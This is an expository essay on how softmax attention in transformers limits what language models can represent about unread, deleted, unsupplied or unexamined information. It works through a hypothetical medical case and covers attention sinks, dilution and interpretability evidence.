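# Softmax attention and absent information: whether language models represent what they have not attended to

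## What can be absent, and what it means to represent it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces probabilities for what comes next. Nearly all such models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017) introduced for machine translation. Its central step, attention, mixes information from earlier parts of a text into the part being processed, giving some words more weight than others. The weights add up to a fixed total, so giving one word more leaves less for the rest. It is far from obvious what a model can represent about words that receive little weight, or about information it never received.

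In a hypothetical case, a doctor pastes a patient's notes into a chat and asks for a painkiller. The model recommends a drug that is dangerous for people with kidney disease, and its answer omits the kidney disease recorded on page 3 of the notes. Several kinds of failure could produce this answer, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the model works.

### How a transformer gets from notes to a drug

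A transformer works on tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. At each position in the text it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, which initially comes from a lookup table with one entry per token. To represent word order, the basic design that Phuong and Hutter (2022) give as pseudocode in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* adds a second vector for the position. *Position* (2026) explains that many current models instead introduce position during the attention step.

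The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, six in the original model's decoder and often dozens now. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state. Each component of a layer computes something from the hidden state and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Feed-forward networks process each position separately. Only attention heads carry information from one position to another, so information from the kidney line can reach the position where the model outputs the drug's name only through them.

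A head computes a query, q, from the hidden state at the current position. From the hidden state at every position up to and including that one it computes a key, k, and a value, v. All of these are shorter vectors, which the head gets by multiplying hidden states by matrices of learned numbers. The inner product of query and key, q·k, measures how well they match, and the softmax function turns the matches into shares:

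αᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and αᵢ is the attention weight on position i. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights add up to one. If three positions have scaled matches of 4, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The head multiplies each value by its weight, sums the results, passes the sum through one more matrix and adds it to the hidden state at the current position. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) still gives the same formula, in slightly different notation. A head with nothing to retrieve must still put its weight somewhere, often on an attention sink such as the first token.

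A causal mask stops heads from drawing on later text. It sets the attention score for every later position to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so those positions get zero weight.

Each layer runs several heads in parallel (eight in the original model), each with its own matrices. The kidney line therefore has a separate attention weight for every head in every layer, from every later position. If one head gives the line little weight, another may still carry its information forward. The information may also move in stages, first into the hidden state at the bottom of page 3 and from there to the end of the notes.

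After the last layer, a matrix turns the hidden state at the last position into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities are the model's whole output at each step, so it can warn that something is missing only through the text it generates.

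Researchers who study the insides of such networks use the term "feature" for a direction in the hidden state that stands for a concept, such as kidney disease. The further the state extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is active. Researchers look for directions rather than single neurons because networks often seem to pack unrelated concepts into one neuron, which Anthropic's researchers discuss in their Transformer Circuits Thread.

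A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from hidden states. For instance, they could train one to tell whether a hidden state came from a note with or without kidney disease.

An intervention is a change to a model's input or internal values, made to see what the output depends on. Examples include deleting the line about kidney disease from the notes, or cancelling the kidney-disease direction in the hidden states without changing the text.

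### Four ways for the kidney disease to go missing

In the original case, the line about kidney disease is on page 3. If the attention heads that contributed to the recommendation gave that line almost no weight, the kidney disease is *unread*, meaning that it is in the context but lightly weighted. The word is shorthand, because those heads did compare their queries with the line's keys, but the line's resulting contribution was tiny.

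Now suppose that a clerk cut the line about kidney disease before the doctor pasted the notes, so that the information is *deleted*. The cut can leave traces, such as a jump in the page numbers or a later entry that refers to "the renal diagnosis above", but it has no token of its own, so there is no key for a query to match. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as the explanation for poor results in tests with deleted text. A model that has both the original and the cut version in its context can compare them, but a model that has only the cut version must guess from the traces.

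In a third version, the patient has kidney disease but no one has tested for it, so the notes never included it. The information is *unsupplied*, meaning that it is needed but was never given. A careful doctor would ask for a kidney test before prescribing, and ideally the model would too.

Deleting a fact cleanly can leave the same text as never supplying it. If the clerk left no traces and the model never gets the original, the tokens are identical in both cases, and so are the hidden states. No probe could then tell whether the clerk deleted the fact or nobody supplied it. *Before the Choice* (2026) makes the general point that the complete input to a deterministic model constrains its activations, so we should not expect hidden states to contain knowledge that is new relative to that input. Training could still have left the model with an expectation that notes of this type mention the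 kidneys. Hidden states could then represent that an expected mention is missing, but not that a clerk removed it.

In the last version, the notes are complete and the kidney disease gets plenty of weight. A second painkiller would be safe for this patient. The model's training covered it and nothing in the notes rules it out, but the model never weighs it against the first. That option is *unexamined*, meaning it was available to the model but never worked through. Because the missing thing is a computation rather than part of the input, this absence is the hardest of the four to establish from outside. An investigator can check page 3 for a missing line, but the model might have compared the two drugs within its layers without mentioning the comparison in its answer.

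### Encoded, used, reported

In the example with the complete notes, information about the kidney disease is *encoded* if someone can read it from the hidden states, *used* if it affects the output, and *reported* if the model states it. People easily assume that one of these implies the next.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that encodes information it doesn't use. The network takes three numbers, i, j and k, and returns their sum. Its middle layer has three units, holding i + j, i + j + k, and k, and the output copies the second unit and multiplies the other two by zero. A probe on the first unit would read i + j perfectly, yet that unit has no effect on the output. Similarly, a medical model could encode a patient's kidney disease in its hidden states but recommend the same drug it would have recommended without that information. *Amnesic Probing*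 (2020) makes the general point that a successful probe is no evidence for or against the model's use of what the probe reads.

Encoding alone also shows little because it may be automatic. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) points out that if different prompts always lead to different hidden states, then one could in principle extract from the states anything one could extract from the prompt. The kidney disease would then be encoded whenever it is in the notes, even if every head gave it a tiny weight. A probe's success means more when the probe is simple and a comparison shows that it is not just reconstructing the text, but even then the probe measures only how accessible the information is.

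Evidence of use has to come from an intervention. One could rewrite the line on page 3 to say that the kidneys are healthy, and see whether the drug changes. Or one could edit the hidden states directly by removing every direction from which a linear probe can recover the property, which *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) describes as making the model "forget" it. Removing any directions may do damage, so *Amnesic Probing* includes a control that removes the same number at random. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) briefly explains that control and the argument behind it.

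If a model uses information, it must encode it somewhere. Components communicate across layers and positions only through the residual stream (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026), so if a line on page 3 changes the drug in the model's answer, information from that line must pass through hidden states. A probe that finds nothing may be applied to the wrong layer or position, or may test for the wrong kind of pattern.

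A model can use information without reporting it, for example by halving the dose because of page 3 and never mentioning kidneys. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* (Mazor, 2025) gives a similar example in people, where an internal model of the body guides a person's movements though the person may be unable to describe it. A model can also report information without using it, as when it writes "in view of the patient's kidney disease" and recommends what it would have recommended anyway. Or it may append "check kidney function" to every answer about painkillers, so the phrase carries no information about this patient.

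Whether any of this amounts to *representing* the disease is disputed. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) gives the example of smoke, which indicates fire without representing it. Representations, unlike smoke, can be wrong, as when a piece of rope sets off the idea of a snake. For language models, Harding proposed in 2023 that activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if the system uses that information for its task, and if they can also misrepresent it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions similar to the first two but drops the third, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. The two accounts agree on the point that matters most for the doctor, which is that a trace of the kidney disease does not represent it if the trace can be read but the system doesn't use it.

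### Lacking a representation and representing a lack

A model whose hidden states carry no usable trace of the kidney disease lacks a representation of it, which is different from representing that the notes contain nothing about kidneys. *Filling in Versus Finding Out* (Dennett, 1992) makes this distinction for human vision. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, yet people see no hole there. Dennett argued that the brain doesn't need to fill the hole in, as the usual explanation held. No part of the visual system has ever received input from that region, so no part requires any, and nothing registers its absence. On his account, the brain ignores the gap without representing it. Others have disputed the physiology, but the distinction doesn't depend on it.

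Mazor holds that to represent something as absent, a person must know that they would know if it were present. His example is a shopper who smells no durian, a pungent fruit, and wonders whether the shop has none or their nose has failed. The shopper sniffs a mandarin and can smell it. This tells them only that their nose works, but it rightly makes them more confident that the shop has no durians.

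For the medical model, the same inference assumes that the notes would mention kidney disease if the patient had it, and that this mention would have affected the hidden states that produced the answer. The first assumption fails if the fact was never supplied or was deleted, and the second fails if the line goes unread. In either case, a model that treats a lack of information as evidence of health wrongly concludes that the patient has no kidney disease.

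An absence is also easier to notice when the expectation is precise. A missing J is easy to spot between I and K. A transformer can more easily notice that a kidney result is missing from a printed form with a blank after "Kidney function:" than from free prose that never raises the subject, because the label supplies tokens, which have keys. Mazor argues that, in people, rules of thumb cannot replace self-knowledge. A network trained on very many medical notes might manage with less, perhaps with a learned association between notes of a certain kind and a request for a kidney test. His argument does not settle that empirical question.

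### Knowing that, and knowing what

Someone reading notes with pages numbered 1, 2, 4 can tell that something is missing, but not what. Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, distinguishes knowing that something is missing from knowing what is missing by the order of two symbols. If K means "the agent knows" and M(x) means "x is missing", then K∃x M(x) means that the agent knows something is missing, while ∃x K M(x) means that there is a particular thing the agent knows to be missing. The second formula implies the first, but not vice versa. *Beyond knowing that* (2016) builds logics of knowing what and knowing how on formulas of the second form.

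A harder case is a fact that has never crossed the agent's mind. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2006) points out that standard propositional logics of knowledge and awareness cannot express that an agent knows there are facts it is unaware of, unless there is a specific fact that the agent knows it is unaware of. The paper's logic adds quantifiers and can express this general knowledge. So an agent can coherently have a general sense that its knowledge is incomplete without any sense of what is missing.

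In a model, "knowing that" something is missing would be a signal in the hidden states that rises whenever the context lacks something the task needs, whatever that is. "Knowing what" is missing would require the signal to differ between a missing kidney result and a missing list of allergies. It would also require some standard of relevance, because the notes also lack facts that nobody would count as missing, such as the patient's shoe size.

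A question's wording can obscure whether a model detects that something is missing or identifies what is missing. "Do these notes mention kidney disease?" is a presence check, in which the doctor names the item and the model only has to search for it. A correct "no" is useful, but it does not establish that the model would have detected the gap unprompted. "Is anything missing that you need?" comes closer to testing whether the model detects that something is missing, and "List what is missing" also requires it to identify what.

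When a consideration is unread, deleted, unsupplied or unexamined, do a transformer's hidden states encode that something is missing, and do they encode what is missing? If they do, does the signal change the answer, and does the model's output mention it? This matters a great deal to the doctor, because a good enough method might have caught the omission if the model that recommended the wrong drug carried a usable sign of it.

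## What the mathematics of softmax permits

A head's attention weights sum to one, which limits how much a token with a small weight can change that head's output. This limit applies only to one head at one position, so the token can still affect the model's answer through other heads or positions.

### How little a lightly weighted token can matter

Let o be a head's output at some position, meaning the weighted sum of values before the last matrix multiplication. Suppose that token j disappears and all the other scores stay the same. The remaining weights keep their proportions, and each grows by a factor of 1/(1 − αⱼ) so that the total is one again. If o′ is the output without token j, the original output was

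o = αⱼvⱼ + (1 − αⱼ)o′

Subtracting o′ from both sides gives

o − o′ = αⱼ(vⱼ − o′)

The token's influence is therefore its weight times the difference between its value and the head's output without it. *PeekKV* (2026) proves the same identity in a slightly different form, for a method that chooses which tokens a model can drop from memory. If no value vector is longer than V, then o′ can't be longer than V either, because it is an average of value vectors, so removing the token moves the output by at most 2αⱼV.

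Suppose the patient's notes have 1,000 tokens, and a head gives one token a score (the scaled match between query and key) of 10 and the rest 0. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,026, the top token's weight is 22,026/23,025, or about 0.957, and each of the others gets 1/23,025, or about 0.00004. Removing one of the low-scoring tokens changes the output by at most 0.00009V. Models often store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart, so rounding would usually erase a change this small.

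A token's attention weight alone doesn't determine its influence on the output. If its value vector vⱼ equals o′, the attention output over the remaining tokens, removing the token doesn't change the output, however large its weight. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) therefore scores tokens by the effect of deleting them instead of by their attention weights.

Lightly weighted tokens can also have a combined effect. *MomentKV* (2026) gives the identity for groups of tokens, in which a head's output is exactly a weighted average of what the kept tokens and the removed tokens would each produce alone. In the example, the 999 light tokens together hold 4.3% of the weight. If the patient's diabetes comes up on every page, many of these tokens' values may point in a similar direction, and the output will then contain a faint trace of diabetes. A single line of 20 tokens about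 the kidneys holds only 0.09% of the weight.

Longer texts make this worse because every extra token adds to the denominator. With a million other tokens scored 0, the token scored 10 gets a weight of 0.022 instead of 0.957. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found this dilution in a small model they had trained to pick the right document from a collection. As the collection grew, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01.

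### Why one head does not settle it

Even in that model, individual heads ranked the right document first more often than the model named it. Some heads still located information that was almost gone from the layer's combined output.

Information can also reach the end of the notes indirectly. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) analyzes a simplified transformer with one head per layer and no residual stream or feed-forward networks. In this model, the weights along each route through the layers multiply, and a token's total weight in the final output is the sum of these products over all its routes. Suppose a first-layer head at the bottom of page 3 gives the kidney line a weight of 0.9, and a second-layer head at the end of the notes gives the bottom of page 3 a weight of 0.8. That route contributes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, even if the second head's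 direct weight on the kidney line is 0.00004.

Real transformers have many more routes, and their feed-forward networks can amplify small differences. To show from weights alone that the kidney line had no effect on the drug, an investigator would have to find negligible weights on every route from the line to the answer. Intervening on the line would be much easier.

### Small weights and exact zeros

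In exact arithmetic, softmax gives every finite score a weight above zero. Zero weights come from changes to the basic formula or from the limits of computer arithmetic. Later layers could in principle amplify a contribution that has a tiny weight, but a weight of zero removes the contribution entirely.

The causal mask is one such change. Sparse attention is another, which lets each position attend to only some of the earlier tokens, usually to save computation. Some alternatives to softmax, such as sparsemax and entmax, can also give individual tokens a weight of exactly zero. Gong (2026) points out in *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens* that the weights in these alternatives still sum to one, so a head can't give every token a weight of zero.

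Zeros can also appear partway through a conversation. While a model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, in the KV cache. To save space, some systems evict the entries that seem least useful, and under the rule in *Make Each Token Count* (2026) an evicted token can't come back. If the doctor first asks about an antibiotic and the kidney line gets little weight, evicting it barely changes that answer, as the influence formula predicts. But if the doctor then asks for a painkiller, the key that the query would have matched is gone. The kidney line is now deleted, not just unread, for any head whose cache has lost it, although information that earlier layers had already copied from it to other positions survives.

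Finally, a computer can round a weight down to zero, which programmers call underflow. Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues studied this in *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026), using models with ALiBi, which represents word order by subtracting a penalty from each score in proportion to distance. In bfloat16, the exponential of anything below about −92 becomes zero (the threshold for 32-bit numbers is about −103). If all scores are 0 before the penalty, a head that subtracts 0.5 per token therefore gives zero weight to every token 185 or more positions back. With ALiBi's default penalties in a layer of 16 heads, 36.6% of the weights have underflowed at a distance of 2,048 tokens. Most current models instead use RoPE, which has no such penalty.

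The zeros themselves may do little harm, because a weight of 10⁻³⁹ is apparently about as useless as a weight of zero. Schröder and colleagues trained models with 148 million parameters and tested whether they could retrieve a passphrase from texts longer than those in training. With default ALiBi the models scored 0.08 out of 1. Capping the penalty, which prevents underflow, left the score at 0.08. Replacing the distance with its logarithm raised the score to 0.77, but this also softens the penalty at distances far too short to cause underflow. It also lowered scores on a harder test that hides the passphrase in an ordinary document.

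### A head that detects a missing match

Because a head's attention weights have a fixed total, where the weight goes when no token matches its query can also carry information. For example, a hypothetical head could have a query that matches mentions of kidney disease. It gives the first token a score of 10 in every text, which makes that token its default position. A mention of kidney disease scores 15, and all other tokens score 0.

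| What the notes contain | Weight on the default position | Weight on the best match |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 other tokens, no match | 0.957 | none |
| 1,000 other tokens and kidney disease, scored 15 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 1,000 other tokens and liver disease, scored 12 | 0.119 | 0.876 |
| 1,000,000 other tokens, no match | 0.022 | none |

Suppose the default position's value vector has a component along some direction and no other value vector does. The head's output along that direction is then large when the notes don't mention kidney disease and close to zero when they do. A later layer could use this signal to make the model ask for a kidney test. In the terms of the previous section, such a head would help the model represent a lack. If the default position's value vector were near zero, the head would add almost nothing when it found no match, and the hidden state would only lack a mark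 for kidney disease.

The table's last two rows show that a partial match on liver disease or a very long text suppresses most of the signal. The head can also signal that kidney disease is absent when it is present. If the notes contain only "eGFR 25", a test result that indicates severe kidney disease, and the key for that result doesn't match the query, the default position still gets 0.957 of the attention weight.

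The more basic limitation is that the query must already specify kidney disease, so the head only checks whether a specified item is present. The specification could come from the doctor's question, or from training that taught the model to search for kidney function whenever it is about to recommend a painkiller. Detecting a missing list of allergies would require a different query. The same head could produce that query at another position, because queries depend on hidden states, but the hidden state there would first have to represent allergies. Such a head cannot detect that an item is missing if the model never searches for it.

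### Why softmax heads need a default position

Trained models contain heads with default positions. Ran-Milo describes two that other researchers found. In Google's Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found a head that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. In Meta's Llama 2 7B, Guo and colleagues found a head that is active on computer code and attends to the first token in ordinary prose.

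Ran-Milo asked whether such attention sinks are an accident of training or whether some tasks require them, and studied a task modeled on what these heads do. Each input is a sequence of vectors. The first is a fixed start token, exactly one later vector is a trigger, and the rest are ordinary tokens. Every vector has coordinates that mark its type, and all except the start token also have at least two content coordinates, which hold random numbers. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens after the start token, up to and including the trigger. Everywhere else it must output zero. If the trigger is at position 4, the correct output there is the average of tokens 2, 3 and 4. Ran-Milo measures a model by its largest error at any position on any possible input.

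The first theorem shows that a model with a single softmax attention layer can approach zero error only by developing a sink. For any fixed sequence length, vector size and content distribution, and any small ε and δ, there is an error level η such that every model with an error of at most η gives the start token a weight of at least 1 − ε at all non-trigger positions, with probability at least 1 − δ over the inputs.

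The proof starts by assuming the opposite, that nearly perfect models keep giving some ordinary token a weight of at least γ at a position where the output should be zero. Other tokens cannot be cancelling a large contribution from this token, because the same model must also output almost zero on the short sequence that contains only the start token and this one. The start token's own value must be almost zero, because at position 1 the model can attend to nothing else and must output zero. The ordinary token's contribution to the short sequence must therefore be tiny. Adding tokens to a softmax can only lower the existing weights, so its contribution to the full sequence is tiny as well. Since its weight there is at least γ, the value matrix must have erased almost all of the token's content.

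That erasure makes the model fail at the trigger. If it happens on more than a negligible share of inputs, the erased tokens include two that differ clearly in one content coordinate and agree in all the others. When each is placed just before a trigger at position 3, the correct averages differ by half the gap between the two tokens, but the model's outputs can differ noticeably only along the direction of the trigger's own value. With two or more content coordinates, the tokens can be chosen so that their gap doesn't lie along that direction, so the model must get at least one average wrong. For positions after the trigger, the same result applies once the trigger is moved to the end of the sequence.

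The theorem for models with several layers is weaker. On nearly all inputs whose trigger comes at position 3 or later, at least one layer gives the start token a weight of at least 1 − ε at one or more non-trigger positions. If no layer did, the token at position 2 would keep more than ε of its weight on itself in each of the D layers, and so more than εᴰ overall, which would lead to the same contradiction.

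To show that normalisation causes the sink, Ran-Milo constructed a head that solves the task perfectly without a sink. It uses ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero and divides the scores by the number of tokens so far (excluding the start token) instead of by the sum of the exponentials. At the trigger, the head gives a score of 1 to every token except the start token. All its other scores are 0, so at non-trigger positions it puts no weight on any token and outputs zero.

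Experiments on sequences of 16 tokens agreed with the theory. A trained single-layer softmax model put almost all its weight on the start token at every non-trigger position, with almost no variation across 1,000 test inputs, while a ReLU model reached similar accuracy with almost no weight there. Ran-Milo also trained deeper models with several heads and residual connections, which the theorems don't cover. In a softmax model with two heads in each of two layers, every head developed a sink. In a softmax model with four heads in each of four layers, some heads developed sinks and at least one didn't. The deeper ReLU models had no sinks.

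These results establish less about language models than the paper's title suggests. The theorems cover one artificial task and leave out feed-forward networks, residual connections and parallel heads, whose outputs might cancel one another. They give no figure for η, so they can't be used to predict how strong a sink should be in a model with a given error. The proof for several layers uses only position 2, where a head can attend to only two tokens, so it implies little about heads that can attend to thousands.

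*Precision Tracked Transformer via Kalman Filtering, Kriging and Process Noise* (2026) deals with the missing residual connection, but needs other assumptions. Suppose one token's value has length at most ε, and the weighted average of the other tokens' values has length at least m. If a head changes the hidden state by less than δ, it must give that token a weight of at least 1 − (δ + ε)/m. With ε = 0.02, δ = 0.03 and m = 0.5, the weight is at least 0.9. If the other values largely cancel, m is small and the head can leave the hidden state almost unchanged without a strong sink.

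Conversely, a sink doesn't prove that a head is idle. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that sink tokens usually have unusually short value vectors, as one would expect if heads use them to do nothing. However, in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found that sinks in image transformers also served another purpose. Some sinks had values less than a fifth of the usual length, and setting those values to zero barely affected the model's final representations. Others had values of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every position, and removing their contribution did affect the final representations. Attention patterns alone did not distinguish the two kinds of sink.

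In a language model with a causal mask, a sink on the first token can't attend to anything later. If every text starts with the same token, the sink's value is therefore the same for every patient, so it can't convey, for example, that the notes omit the kidneys. Only the weight the sink receives can depend on the notes, as in the hypothetical head above.

### Designs that let a head attend to nothing

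Several newer designs give heads an alternative to a sink. The simplest, often called softmax-plus-one, adds 1 to the denominator:

αᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))

Here zᵢ is the score of token i. The weights on the tokens now sum to less than one, and the remainder, 1/(1 + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)), is assigned to no token. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this remainder the null mass. A head must still learn to produce scores low enough to make the null mass large. If 1,000 tokens all score 0, the null mass is only 0.001, but if they all score −10, it is 0.957.

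*Heads of Security* (2026) describes a more flexible version used in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. Each head learns a score s for an imaginary extra token and discards whatever weight that token receives. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that this is equivalent to multiplying ordinary attention's output by one minus the discarded weight. That factor equals σ(log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − s), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The head thus compares the total strength of its matches with a learned threshold.

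With s = 10, the discarded weight in the kidney example would be 0.957 without a match and 0.007 with one, the same as for the default position. The design therefore computes how badly a search has failed, but later layers receive only the shrunken output, and an output can also be small because the value vectors are short or cancel each other. Some later component would have to turn the weak output into a separate signal to make the failed search explicit.

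Gated attention leaves the softmax unchanged and multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. In the version in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026), the model computes the gate from the current position's hidden state before attention. The gate can therefore switch off an irrelevant search, such as one for kidney disease when the doctor asks about opening hours. But it can't depend on whether the search found anything, so by itself it provides no evidence that the notes lack something.

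Both approaches are effective at removing sinks. According to the survey, softmax-plus-one reduced the share of attention on the first token from 65% to 3.3%. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) found that gates eliminated sinks in models with 1 billion and 15 billion parameters. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that separate gates for each head cut first-token attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, while a gate shared by all heads left it at 30.1%. With the context extended to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on RULER, a benchmark of synthetic long-text tasks, compared with 31.7 without gates. This is good evidence that gates help a model use what is in a long text, at least at that size and length, but a higher RULER score doesn't show that the model detects what is missing.

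Letting the model attend to nothing does not help lightly weighted tokens either. It adds a term to the denominator, which shrinks every token's weight by the same factor, so the kidney line's weight stays just as small relative to the rest. This may explain why Gollapudi and colleagues gained very little from adding such a term that depended on the length of the text. Multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the number of documents worked better because it widens the gaps between scores, which changes the tokens' relative weights.

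Gong extends the idea by redesigning attention so that a token whose vector is zero has no effect on any other token. Under ordinary softmax, such a token scores 0 but still receives some of the weight, because e⁰ is 1. Gong distinguishes such empty tokens from missing data that carry information. A model should respond to a form entry such as "Kidney function: not tested", so making that entry inert would be a mistake.

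Luo and colleagues come closest to using the null mass as information. Their method, OASIS, applies to transformers in which each layer receives a weighted mixture of earlier layers' outputs. It averages the null mass over the heads of each earlier layer and reduces the influence of layers where the average is high, so the model does respond when its heads find nothing. They designed OASIS to limit the damage from storing models in low-precision numbers, and tested it on language modelling, knowledge, reasoning and long texts. The average also does not identify which heads found nothing, so a failed search for kidney results and a failed search for allergies could produce the same number.

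## What measured attention weights say about ignored information

With an open model, researchers can record the weight that every head gives to every earlier position and draw these weights as a map. Suppose the map for the painkiller answer is almost blank over the kidney line on page 3. The model may still have used the line, and a bright patch there would not by itself have shown that it did.

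### The 2019 dispute

Researchers debated these inferences in 2019, mostly for small recurrent networks with a single attention layer. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace trained such networks on tasks like classifying film reviews and finding diabetes in hospital records. A word's attention weight often agreed only weakly with how much the output changed when they removed that word. Keeping the rest of the network fixed, they also often found very different attention weights that gave nearly the same output. They argued that attention weights can't explain an output if quite different weights would have produced it too.

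Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this search ran separately for each input, so a trained network might never produce the alternative weights. They instead trained whole adversarial networks to make similar predictions with different weights, which worked better on some datasets than on others. On several datasets, giving every word the same weight barely lowered accuracy, so the learned weights mattered little there. A simpler network that processed each word without its context did better with the original network's weights than with equal weights or those from the adversarial networks.

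The modest position that survived is that learned weights contain some information about which words matter for a task, but a word's weight doesn't measure its effect on a particular output. The connection is even weaker in transformers because hidden states mix information from different words. By layer 20, the hidden state at the word "kidney" has absorbed information from the text before it, and later positions have absorbed information from it, so the weight on that position doesn't exactly measure attention to that word. Later studies have therefore changed the weights, or what they lead to, and measured the effect on the output.

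### Full attention, no effect

One such study, *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), used "skills", each a block of 20 learned input vectors. One block, placed before a string of digits, makes an otherwise unchanged model rotate the digits left by one place, turning 26647378 into 66473782. The researchers then created a gap between the block and the digits by renumbering the positions as if 20 tokens stood between them, without inserting any tokens. All 66 blocks they tested had worked at least 80% of the time without the gap, but 63 of them worked less than 20% of the time with it.

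For each of 21 blocks that move digits around, the researchers picked out the heads that attended most to the block. With the gap, an attention map would have looked almost the same, because these heads still gave the block between 0.898 and 1.004 times as much attention as before. Yet the skill showed up in at most 6.0% of outputs.

The attention was still necessary. When the researchers blocked all attention to a working block, the skill's presence in the output fell from 100% to 0% in all 22 cases. But an attention weight only shows where a head reads. The head's effect also depends on what it takes from that position and what later layers do with it, and *When Skills Fail to Compose* doesn't establish which of these the gap disrupted.

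The gap was a control. The study was mainly about what happens when a second skill stands between the first one and the digits. In that case attention to the first block did fall, to between 0.17 and 0.83 of its usual level, so lower attention may contribute to the ordinary failures. However, replacing the attention heads' outputs with those from a run in which the first skill worked raised accuracy by less than one percentage point in the cases that met the study's criteria.

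### Concentration as a symptom

If one position takes half of a head's weight, the rest of the text shares the other half. When a model with this pattern performs badly, the concentration seems a natural explanation. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) includes a case where this explanation could be tested.

Researchers optimised a single input vector until an unchanged model could reproduce a whole passage from it. In Llama-3.1-8B, one vector held 1,438 tokens on average. They then placed such a vector before the ordinary text of questions from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible of four endings. Accuracy fell from 61.9% to about 41%, although the full text was still in the context. The vector also received 20–60% of the attention in some layers.

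To test whether that attention caused the damage, Tarasov and colleagues blocked all later positions from attending to the vector, in progressively more layers. When they blocked layers from the first upward, accuracy returned to normal after only the first several, even though the late layers, where the vector drew the most attention, could still attend to it. When they blocked from the last layer downward, accuracy stayed near its damaged level until they reached the early layers. The damage therefore came from early layers that gave the vector less weight. Two smaller models, Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B, behaved the same way.

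The vector occupied the first position, where attention sinks usually form, which may partly explain why late layers attended to it so heavily with so little effect. An optimised vector is also unlike anything in a patient's notes. The experiment doesn't rule out that concentrated attention causes omissions in other cases, but it is a good reason not to infer that from an attention map.

### Dilution

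Concentration on a sink is one way for a relevant passage to lose weight. A more ordinary way is that someone adds text. Suppose that a head gives n relevant tokens a total weight of α₀, and let Z be the sum of their exponentiated scores. The sum over the whole context is then Z/α₀. Now add m tokens whose exponentiated scores are on average ρ times those of the relevant ones. They add (m/n)ρZ to the denominator, so the relevant tokens' weight becomes

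α = α₀ / (1 + α₀ρm/n)

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) derived this for models that answer questions about live video, in *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding*. For example, a head might give 0.6 of its weight to 1,000 tokens about the current admission. If the doctor pastes in another 4,000 tokens of old records that match the query half as well (ρ = 0.5), the weight falls to 0.6/2.2, or 0.27. If the old records match only a hundredth as well, it falls to 0.59. If the relevant tokens' original weight α₀ was at least 0.5, adding twice as many tokens that match equally well reduces that weight by at least half.

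The paper calls this a bound, but it is exact for given scores. The formula covers one head at one position, with no mask between the old and new text, and assumes that the added tokens don't change the old scores. That holds in the first layer if the old tokens keep their positions. In later layers, the added tokens can change the hidden states and therefore the scores, so the formula can't predict those layers' new weights from their old ones.

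A head can resist dilution by scoring relevant tokens further above the rest, and the necessary margin grows only logarithmically with the number of tokens. To keep a weight of 0.9 on one token against 1,000 others that score 0, the head needs a score of 9.1, and against a million it needs 16.0. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that transformers struggle to maintain such margins, and calls an effective context shorter than the nominal one a mathematical necessity. That claim seems too strong, because a loss is mathematically necessary only if the scores have a ceiling, and how high a trained model's scores can go is an empirical question.

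The effect of dilution on answers is also hard to isolate. Li and colleagues compared a model that received the four latest frames of a video with one that also received eight earlier frames, which raised the number of visual tokens from about 256 to 765. If the old frames matched the query as well as the new ones did, the new ones could have lost half their attention weight or more. Yet accuracy on questions about the current scene fell only from 55.6% to 53.9%.

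Accuracy on questions about things that never happened in the video (false-premise questions) fell much further, from 86.6% to 29.0%. Dilution may have contributed, but the old frames also gave the model more material for making up an answer. In a later design that retrieved one old frame and a short factual note, discarding evidence that failed a relevance check raised accuracy on these questions from 73.1% to 93.5%. Discarding a frame removes both the attention weight it would have received and its misleading content, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

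A further test masked attention between the recent frames and the retrieved evidence, without changing the model's weights or its choice of tools. When the check confirmed the evidence, the mask also stopped the answer from attending directly to the recent frames. Overall accuracy rose from 60.5% to 62.6%. Competition for attention apparently did some harm here, but far less than one might expect from the attention weights alone.

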